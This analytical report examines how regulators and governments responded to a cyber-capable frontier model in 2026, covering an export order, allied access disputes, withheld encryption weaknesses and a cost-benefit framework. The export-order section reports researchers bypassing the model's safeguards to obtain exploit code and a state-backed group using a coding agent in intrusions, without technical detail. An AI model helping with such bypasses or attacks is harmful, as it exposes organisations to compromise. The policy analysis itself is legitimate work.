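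The only figures in the August paper are about attendance. APRA and ASIC do not report how long firms take to install an urgent update, whether that time has fallen since April, how many unsupported systems remain, or how many firms have tested their recovery plans. Their question about fixing flaws "quickly enough" does not specify a time. The evidence they suggest is that firms fix flaws "within acceptable timeframes", so each board can decide for itself what is acceptable.

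The regulators had reason not to set one time limit for critical updates, since a payment system needs more testing than a public website. But they could have asked participants how many days a critical update took in March and in July, and published only the medians. That would have shown whether the letters had made a difference, which the discussions could not do because firms have reason to sound concerned and cooperative in front of their supervisors.

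One of the paper's suggested signs of preparedness is evidence that frontier AI has influenced a firm's governance, risk appetite or investment. This measures how much the firm has reacted, but a firm can spend a lot without becoming much harder to attack.

When ASIC announced the paper, it quoted Constant as saying that threat actors were already using frontier models to find and exploit flaws that might once have taken a team of professionals months to find. ASIC gave no example, and The Record was still reporting no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Both accounts could be true if the attacks were few or secret, but Constant's remark doesn't indicate how common they were.

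APRA has since moved towards closer checks. Its August corporate plan includes reviews of AI governance and of compliance with CPS 230, and APRA promised to keep the overall regulatory burden broadly flat (Cueto, 2026, *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*). In November its chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of its three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*).

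APRA's 2027 stress test will model AI-driven disruption for the first time, according to Insurance Business' *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (2026). Depending on how APRA designs it, the test could produce some of the evidence missing from the August paper, such as how long a bank would take to restore services after losing a supplier. The results will come at least eight months after the letter in which APRA told firms to act promptly.

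## The June 2026 export order: when the home government cuts off a model

In April and May, regulators outside the United States tried to persuade Anthropic to let them use Mythos, but the American government's export order in June showed that Anthropic's consent might not be enough.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, had filters that sent many cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

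Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

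Lutnick restored access in two steps. On June 26, he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On June 30, he lifted the controls on both versions.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Customers worldwide | A small group of Project Glasswing partners |
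| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign employees |
| July 1 | Customers worldwide, with stricter filters | Approved American organisations |

Foreign partners did not get Mythos 5 back when the controls ended. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to them, and ENISA did not use the model until September. The government therefore kept some influence over foreign access without a formal licence requirement. Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

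### The law, and what the government kept private

Export controls restrict which goods and technologies a company may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never for something as broad as all foreign access to a product.

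Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously covers a customer in Canada who queries a model in an American data centre. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

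The law professor Alan Rozenshtein still thought the legal case plausible. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a model's weights are the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so controlling them would hardly affect customers. The government could argue that some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, are also controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers.

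The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters saw a copy of the letter three days later and reported, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Lutnick feared Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. Both accounts can be right, because the letter could raise that fear without identifying what the models can do.

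On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, and asked whether other public models had the same capability. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains most of the questions a foreign supervisor would have wanted answered.

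### The case for the order

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had doubted Anthropic's claims in April, gave the government's side. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

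Officials had good reasons to act quickly. Only safeguards kept the public from accessing a system that Anthropic itself rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. If one bypass worked, others might too. The fear of foreign spies also had a precedent. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Nobody could undo a successful intrusion, but Commerce could lift a licence requirement within weeks if the alarm proved false.

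Anthropic replied that this bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a lot to lose from the order, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison on public models. The company also wrote that CAISI, the American testing institute, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That view of the old safeguards would be hard to reconcile with an emergency order, though this is Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought.

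Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said Commerce does such assessments at CAISI. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision and said that no such review was required.

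The order's design was harder to defend than its timing. It would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, so a criminal in Texas could still have used the same bypass. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it also barred foreign cyber defenders who had been working with the model. The worldwide shutdown did more to contain a dangerous bypass, but it happened only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have had little choice, because without broader AI safety rules it could act only through private letters to individual companies.

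Rozenshtein also describes the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The public evidence supports a short emergency pause better than it supports a ban based on nationality.

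### Early access for Washington

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on how the government would learn about new models. According to Compliance Week, it directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes, so the letter to Anthropic looked to critics like a reversal.

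The dispute arose even though Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Officials changed their minds within days because of the Amazon researchers' bypass. Testing before release, even by a well-equipped government, can't rule out that other people will find problems afterwards.

After the dispute, the framework became harder for companies to refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic promised the American government expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It made no such promise to other governments in the same announcement. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's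 request and gave officials the names of its first partners. If developers keep these commitments, American officials will know more about new models before release, and foreign regulators will depend more on what Washington decides to share.

### What allies said and did

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded on June 14 that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that officials were studying the effects on European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns but objected to how Washington had divided up access.

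Britain said less in public. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the prime minister's office spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access and was told there was "zero chance". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that on June 16 a minister told the House of Lords only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation. She declined to discuss American export decisions.

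British officials were better placed than most to judge the order because AISI had tested both versions before launch, giving them their own evidence about the safeguards. One peer claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but did not address the claim. Despite AISI's work, Britain did not get an exemption from the order.

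The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the guests. Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, and President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability. At the time, Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any of the foreign officials, regulators or experts try its newest model.

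### Losing a tool and losing a test

Companies lost a product they had started to use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology firms. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, add that customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, so having a second cloud provider did not help.

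The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Fable 5 had already been passing many security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Mythos 5 was the greater loss for defenders, but few of them had it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that the shutdown "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, which is plausible for a handful of organisations but less so for whole countries. The damage would have been greater if banks had spent a year building their repair work around the model.

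A bank can protect itself against losing access to a model by keeping a second supplier ready, but a regulator that wants to know whether Fable 5's safeguards work has to test Fable 5. During the shutdown, Sacks said the bypass amounted to a weapon and Anthropic said it was minor. Foreign supervisors without earlier test results had no way to find out who was right. If someone had shared the Amazon prompts, they could perhaps have run them on GPT-5.5, but that would not have tested Anthropic's filters.

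Being unable to test Mythos 5 mattered least while the model was off for everyone, because attackers couldn't use it either. It mattered more after June 26, when American organisations had access again but most foreign testers did not.

### What a country without a frontier developer can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a foreign government can now withdraw it within days. They rule out building a domestic frontier model as a solution for nearly every country. The cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a country that bought one would have to keep reinvesting to keep up.

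A country could build a cheaper model of its own. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a British model costing "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Woodward and Rogoyski's figures suggest that in 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for under $10 million, although the original training run cost several times as much. Such a model could sort security logs or review code, but a bank could not use it to learn what Mythos might find in its payment system.

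They recommend smaller investments. A government could spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open-weight models on its own hardware for critical services. It should store the weights itself, because a foreign government could also restrict a download site. Organisations should have two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and regularly practise switching to the open-weight backup.

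An open-weight backup would have softened the June shutdown, but it would have been weaker at cyber work. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model discussed, completed AISI's simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. When tested on 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of twenty. The United States and China are the two countries producing these models, so a second supplier would often be Chinese, and many governments have security objections to that.

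Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, including staff training, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. AISI's budget of £66 million suggests that this is realistic, though perhaps low for a team of that quality. A single one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, enough to fund AISI for several centuries.

CEPS argues that the EU should invest in the AI Office's ability to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' statements. ENISA had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access, and the shutdown showed that the US government could block access overnight.

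The shutdown complicates CEPS's argument, because Britain already had the kind of testers CEPS wants for Europe, and they lost access along with everyone else. Without access, an in-house team can't test a closed model, but it can still test open-weight models, judge other people's results, and start work on the closed model as soon as it gets permission.

Rapid development strengthens the case for testers over national models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, twelve weeks after the versions they replaced, so ENISA's model was out of date when the Commission confirmed that testing had begun. In March, Britain's cyber security agency had reported that no public model could complete its simulated attack on a company. By July, the strongest closed models completed AISI's simulated network in most attempts. A national model falls further behind with each release, while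 a testing team can test the next model on the same simulated networks. The EU could do this on its secure testing platform, which Techzine reports is due by the end of 2026.

The AI Office's new legal powers don't fully solve the access problem. The office can now demand a model's weights, but under an order like the one in June, Anthropic would need a US licence to give them to European officials. Without one, the company could face criminal penalties in the US for handing over the weights or an EU fine for withholding them.

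Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want dependent countries to negotiate guarantees with the producing ones, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. These guarantees would cost little and would not go out of date with each new model, but the producing government could withdraw them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, because Washington could still deny it GPS in a crisis.

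They also consider that the June order may have been an exception, but reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they have it. The White House's September request to withhold new models from AISI, which it reportedly dropped within weeks, supports their view.

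## The encryption weaknesses of December 2026: a finding announced with its details withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to discover weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they consulted American officials on what to reveal and when. The American government, which had restricted who could use two models with its June export order, thus helped decide in December how much the world would learn about the weaknesses. Access to the models would not have helped foreign regulators much, because they needed the finding itself.

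The recommended remedy implies that the weaknesses are in public-key cryptography, which lets a phone and a bank agree on a secret key over an open network and lets the phone check that a software update came from its maker. Most of it uses either RSA, a method from 1978, or elliptic curves, a newer method with shorter keys.

### The week of December 2

The week began on Monday, November 30, with separate research that later confused many people. Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin calls the result academically interesting but of little practical relevance without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Woollacott reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says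 NCSC* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

On December 2, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA also signed a calmer statement that day with the cyber agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for faster migration. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

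Bitcoin fell by more than 25%, from near $59,600 at Tuesday's close to near $43,200 on Saturday afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone who could forge those signatures could steal coins.

On Thursday the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was real and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The Financial Times reported the same day that Anthropic and OpenAI had made it, according to Constantin in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The two companies confirmed this in a joint statement on Saturday, December 5. Bitcoin rose by about $1,400 within three minutes, then lost the gain. The companies had not said whether the discovery affected elliptic curves, which Bitcoin owners most needed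 to know.

### What the companies disclosed

In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say their researchers separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards agency, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

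The companies did not name the algorithms, and they say they will not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. NIST approved its long-term plan for replacing the old algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on October 21. Six weeks later, it promised a faster timetable. Without the discovery dates, a foreign agency that based its schedule on NIST's plan can't tell whether the plan was already out of date when NIST approved it.

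The companies also did not say how severe the weaknesses are. Cryptographers call a method broken when someone finds an attack that is meaningfully faster than the best one known, even if nobody could run it in practice. An attacker should need about 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat a 256-bit elliptic curve. An attack that took 2¹¹⁰ steps would count as a break but still be far from practical, whereas one that took 2⁷⁰ would be feasible for a government with a large data centre. The public statements are consistent with a wide range of figures between these two.

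This finding is in one respect easier to verify than Anthropic's claims about Mythos. A competent mathematician can check a written attack without using the model that found it, whereas testing Mythos meant running it. A government can therefore become nearly certain that the attack works if it receives the method, but otherwise has to rely on someone else's word.

### Post-quantum cryptography, and why moving to it takes years

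A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one, and predictions of when anyone will vary widely. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers could solve quickly. The companies say the newly found weaknesses do not extend to these problems, so a defence designed against quantum computers would also work here.

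Writing standards for quantum-resistant encryption took most of a decade. Bellovin recounts that the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 advised those that had not yet moved to save their money for quantum-resistant methods. Those methods did not yet have standards. NIST ran an open process to choose them and published the first standards in 2024.

Each organisation now has to find every place it uses the old methods, including in products it bought from others. Two systems that communicate must both support the new method before either can drop the old one. The NSA warns that some devices are especially difficult to switch because their makers built the check on software updates into the hardware. If that check uses an old algorithm, the owner may have to replace the device.

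American deadlines reflect how slow this is. In June, the president ordered agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026).

### Two American notices on one day

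The NSA wrote in its own notice that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in its joint statement with the other two agencies, it agreed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

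The two statements are compatible on a close reading. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and the second statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The agencies' wording would still be accurate if an intelligence service could read a few targets' messages at great expense, though that would be an immediate threat to those targets.

The notices were also written for different readers. The NSA was addressing people who protect classified and military information, some of which Bellovin says has to stay secret for 75 years or more. An adversary can record such messages now and decrypt them whenever a method becomes available, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. The joint statement was for everyone else, including people whose data doesn't need such long protection. Bellovin gives his own Amazon purchase history as an example.

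The NSA was also a month away from a January 1 deadline under its own programme for national security systems, according to Otto in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). This older deadline may explain some of its urgency that week.

How a foreign regulator reads the announcement should depend on what it oversees. A health ministry whose hospitals keep patient records for decades is in a similar position to the NSA's readers. For a bank supervisor, most payment messages lose their value quickly, so recording them to decrypt later does little harm. But banks also use digital signatures to check who is authorising a payment, and a forger could do a lot of damage as soon as an attack became practical. A bank is safe from forgery as long as it stops accepting the old signature method before then. The phrase "no immediate threat" therefore matters a great deal to a bank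 supervisor, but the three agencies called it only their "current assessment", made in consultation with the companies.

### Britain's answer, and what other countries had to go on

The NCSC responded on the day of the American notices with an announcement whose heading "advises urgent action" on migration, and which included a comment from its chief executive, Richard Horne. On Thursday, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, gave journalists a fuller account. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said, according to Martin in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

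Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack required a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", and said people generally should not worry about their bank accounts. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but called it neither imminent nor pervasive.

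The word "valid" is a stronger endorsement than a government could normally give after only a briefing. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which employs mathematicians who could check an attack if the NSA supplied the details. Whitehouse did not say whether they had checked this one. If they hadn't, his confirmation adds little to the NSA's.

The NCSC called for urgent action but did not change its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said some organisations might have treated the dates as more optional than the agency intended, and that they could no longer argue that quantum computers "may never turn up". He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement that way.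 Much of the remaining work is probably in older equipment and companies' internal systems, which are harder to update.

Other governments' positions depended heavily on whether they had received the same classified details. In their statement, the companies mention reporting the weaknesses only to the American government. Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes alliance, so the NSA could have briefed them through similar channels. Germany, France, Japan, India and Singapore are outside it, though the NSA may have briefed some of them separately.

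An authority in one of those countries could still learn something useful from London without a briefing. Whitehouse had established publicly that the discovery was separate from the lattice papers and affected algorithms in use. His comment about bank accounts was the most relevant one for financial supervisors. But he passed on a judgement without the reasons for it, so a supervisor in Frankfurt or Mumbai could not use it to tell a bank which system to fix first.

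Asking local experts might not have helped. The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers were mostly silent about the unpublished work. As he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk.

NIST (2026) gave foreign standards bodies slightly more guidance. On December 3 it said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian objects that NIST based its stated confidence on the research "reported by Anthropic", which probably meant the published lattice papers. Only the companies, in a statement two days after NIST's, said explicitly that the secret weaknesses did not affect the standards.

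### Guessing the algorithm

Outsiders began trying to work out the withheld details from the NSA's technical guidance. Matishak and Martin report that the agency told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

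Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such advance. Bellovin reads the NSA's guidance similarly. He adds that the agency's continued acceptance of RSA suggests AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA probably depends on.

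The NSA may have only been restating its existing policy when it published the list. It had not approved any of those methods for national security systems, and it did not say that anyone had broken them. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier later heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. This supports Valsorda's inference, but the source is anonymous, and Schneier did not say how practical the attack was.

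Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people more broadly to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He knew more than Valsorda but was more constrained in what he could say, and naming both of the main methods avoided revealing which one had the problem. A regulator therefore had to choose between Prince's broad advice and Valsorda's more specific but less informed advice.

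### The argument about secrecy

One argument for withholding the details is that migration is slow. The maintainers of OpenBSD could patch the flaw that Mythos found, but no patch can fix a weakness in the mathematics of an elliptic curve. Everyone who uses the curve has to replace it, and until they do, publishing the method would help attackers far more than defenders. Naming only the algorithm would be less dangerous, but would still show a rival government with a capable model where to look.

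Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. They defend the research by pointing out that people come to trust cryptography because it survives attempts to break it. They also warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Another lab could find the same weaknesses and tell nobody, which is a good reason to migrate quickly but weakens the case for long-term secrecy.

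The secrecy was also incomplete, because attackers could read the NSA's guidance and Valsorda's analysis as easily as bank engineers could. If Valsorda is right, capable attackers already know roughly where to search, but firms still lack the official confirmation that would justify spending money on that algorithm first.

Firms need to know which algorithms and key sizes are weak to choose a temporary fix. A bank might use elliptic curves in its mobile app and RSA in its links to other banks. If only the smaller curves are weak, it can move the app to a larger curve or to 3,072-bit RSA fairly soon and take longer over the rest. If RSA is weak too, that work is wasted. A bank that planned to modernise by replacing RSA with 256-bit curves might make itself less secure.

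Soghoian's larger worry is that people will panic. He expects something like the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and the Snowden documents showed that it had put backdoors into standards, so a foreign regulator has reason to look for more than the NSA's word. However, the agency is telling the owners of America's most sensitive networks to adopt the same family of methods, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew they were weak.

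The secrecy may become more formal. The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such rules could make it harder for foreign cryptographers to check the next finding for their own governments, depending on how officials write them.

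### Why faster migration makes sense anyway

Most of the advice does not depend on the withheld details. The table lists four possibilities, the last of which concerns the new standards rather than the undisclosed weaknesses.

| If it turns out that... | Useful stopgap | Does moving to post-quantum methods help? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on 256-bit elliptic curves is practical | A larger curve, or RSA with at least 3,072-bit keys | Yes, and the stopgap buys time |
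| RSA is seriously weakened too | Probably none among the older methods | Yes, urgently |
| The weaknesses are real but too expensive to exploit | None needed yet | Yes, because attacks improve and quantum computers may arrive |
| Someone later breaks the new standards | None yet | Only if the firm can change methods again |

Schneier, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), was surprised by the NSA's advice because the new algorithms are much younger than RSA, so cryptographers have had less time to attack them. Anthropic had also said that its lattice papers lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards. A firm can reduce the risk that a new algorithm is broken by using it together with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both, but this gives less protection if the old one is already weak.

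A more lasting answer is cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything. The NCSC recommended it on December 3 in *Cryptographic agility* (2026), and the NSA tells buyers to make sure equipment has enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

A regulator that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can still immediately ask firms to list where they use public-key cryptography, to ask their suppliers when products will support the new standards, and to stop buying equipment that can't be updated. Firms can then rank their systems by how long the data has to stay secret and how hard each system is to replace. The ranking might change when the details come out, but the list would still be useful.

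Faster migration is expensive and risky, even when it is the right decision. Firms have to pay for new hardware, and a hurried change to encryption can cut off customers or take down a payment system. The work also needs some of the same engineers who have been installing the extra security updates since Mythos. In May, Japan's Financial Services Agency had already judged it unrealistic for banks to expand their IT staff quickly. A regulator that asks for both jobs at once should say which one can wait. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reports that the experts he interviewed saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

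It is harder to say how quickly organisations should replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, moved their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The NCSC, which has at least heard about the discovery from the NSA, left its date for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. The difference may only reflect that two young software companies can replace their encryption much faster than a country's hospitals and power stations can. But the companies are spending their own money to finish earlier, which is some evidence that they consider the weaknesses serious, and a regulator outside the classified channels has little other evidence about timing. Such a regulator could reasonably ask large banks and cloud providers to aim for a date closer to 2027 and give operators of old equipment longer.

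Even a firm that meets the earlier date can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. If the old method fails, anyone with the recordings can read them, so organisations with secrets that must be kept for years have the strongest reason to start switching before they know which method is weak.

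## Did regulators react too much or too little?

Regulators over-react when they do more than the evidence available at the time justifies, and under-react when they do less. This does not depend on whether an attack later happens, just as insuring a house is not a mistake merely because the house never burns down. Judging the response to Mythos therefore requires some idea of how much evidence would justify each measure.

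### How sure a regulator has to be

Suppose a developer claims that criminals could use its new model to break into banks. A measure against this threat is worth taking if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the claim is true, L is the loss if it is true and nobody does anything, r is the share of that loss that the measure avoids, and C is the cost of the measure.

An announcement can change p, the probability that the claim is true. The change is easiest to calculate with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The regulator estimates how likely the developer was to make the claim if it is true, divides this by how likely the developer was to make it if it is false, and multiplies the odds by the result. If the developer would have announced a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the result is one and the odds stay the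 same.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the announcement, a regulator puts p at 0.30, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, about 0.43. It thinks the developer would announce a real capability with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.5, perhaps to impress investors or because it had misread its own tests. The announcement multiplies the odds by 1.8, which raises p to about 0.44. An independent institute then runs a test that detects a real capability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds by eight and raises p to about 0.86.

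If the loss L is $10 billion and a measure avoids 5% of it, the measure saves $500 million when the claim is true. If the measure costs $200 million, its expected savings exceed its cost only when p, the probability that the claim is true, is above 0.40. If it costs $400 million, p must be above 0.80.

| Evidence | p | Expected saving | Worth $200 million? | Worth $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
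| None yet | 0.30 | $150 million | No | No |
| Announcement | 0.44 | $218 million | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Announcement and positive test | 0.86 | $430 million | Yes | Yes |
| Announcement and negative test | 0.15 | $73 million | No | No |

The announcement only just justifies the less burdensome measure. If the regulator thinks there is a 0.7 chance, rather than 0.5, that the developer would announce a capability it doesn't have, p rises only to 0.36 and the measure is no longer worth taking.

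An advisory costs much less. If it costs $5 million in total and avoids just 0.5% of the loss, it is worth sending when p is above 0.10, which in this example was true before the developer announced anything. This fits what happened in 2026, when the Five Eyes cyber agencies acknowledged that their recommended actions were "not new". Most of the advice also protects firms against ordinary criminals, which the formula leaves out. A regulator can therefore send an advisory immediately and wait for a test before ordering anything expensive. For Mythos, that meant waiting six days for AISI's first results.

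L is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has a good estimate of it. Raising L from $10 billion to $100 billion lowers the p needed to justify the $400 million measure from 0.80 to 0.08. An official who argues mainly from the size of the disaster, as Satsuki Katayama did in Japan, can therefore justify almost any measure. Estimating r helps limit this problem, since a measure that would not reduce the loss, such as a domestic ban aimed at foreign criminals, wastes money however large the loss is.

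### Ten warnings from one source

Suppose ten regulators repeat the developer's claim without checking it. They would have repeated it just as readily if it were false, so their warnings don't change the odds, and p stays at 0.44. A bank that mistook the ten warnings for ten independent announcements would multiply the odds by 1.8 ten times and become more than 99% sure.

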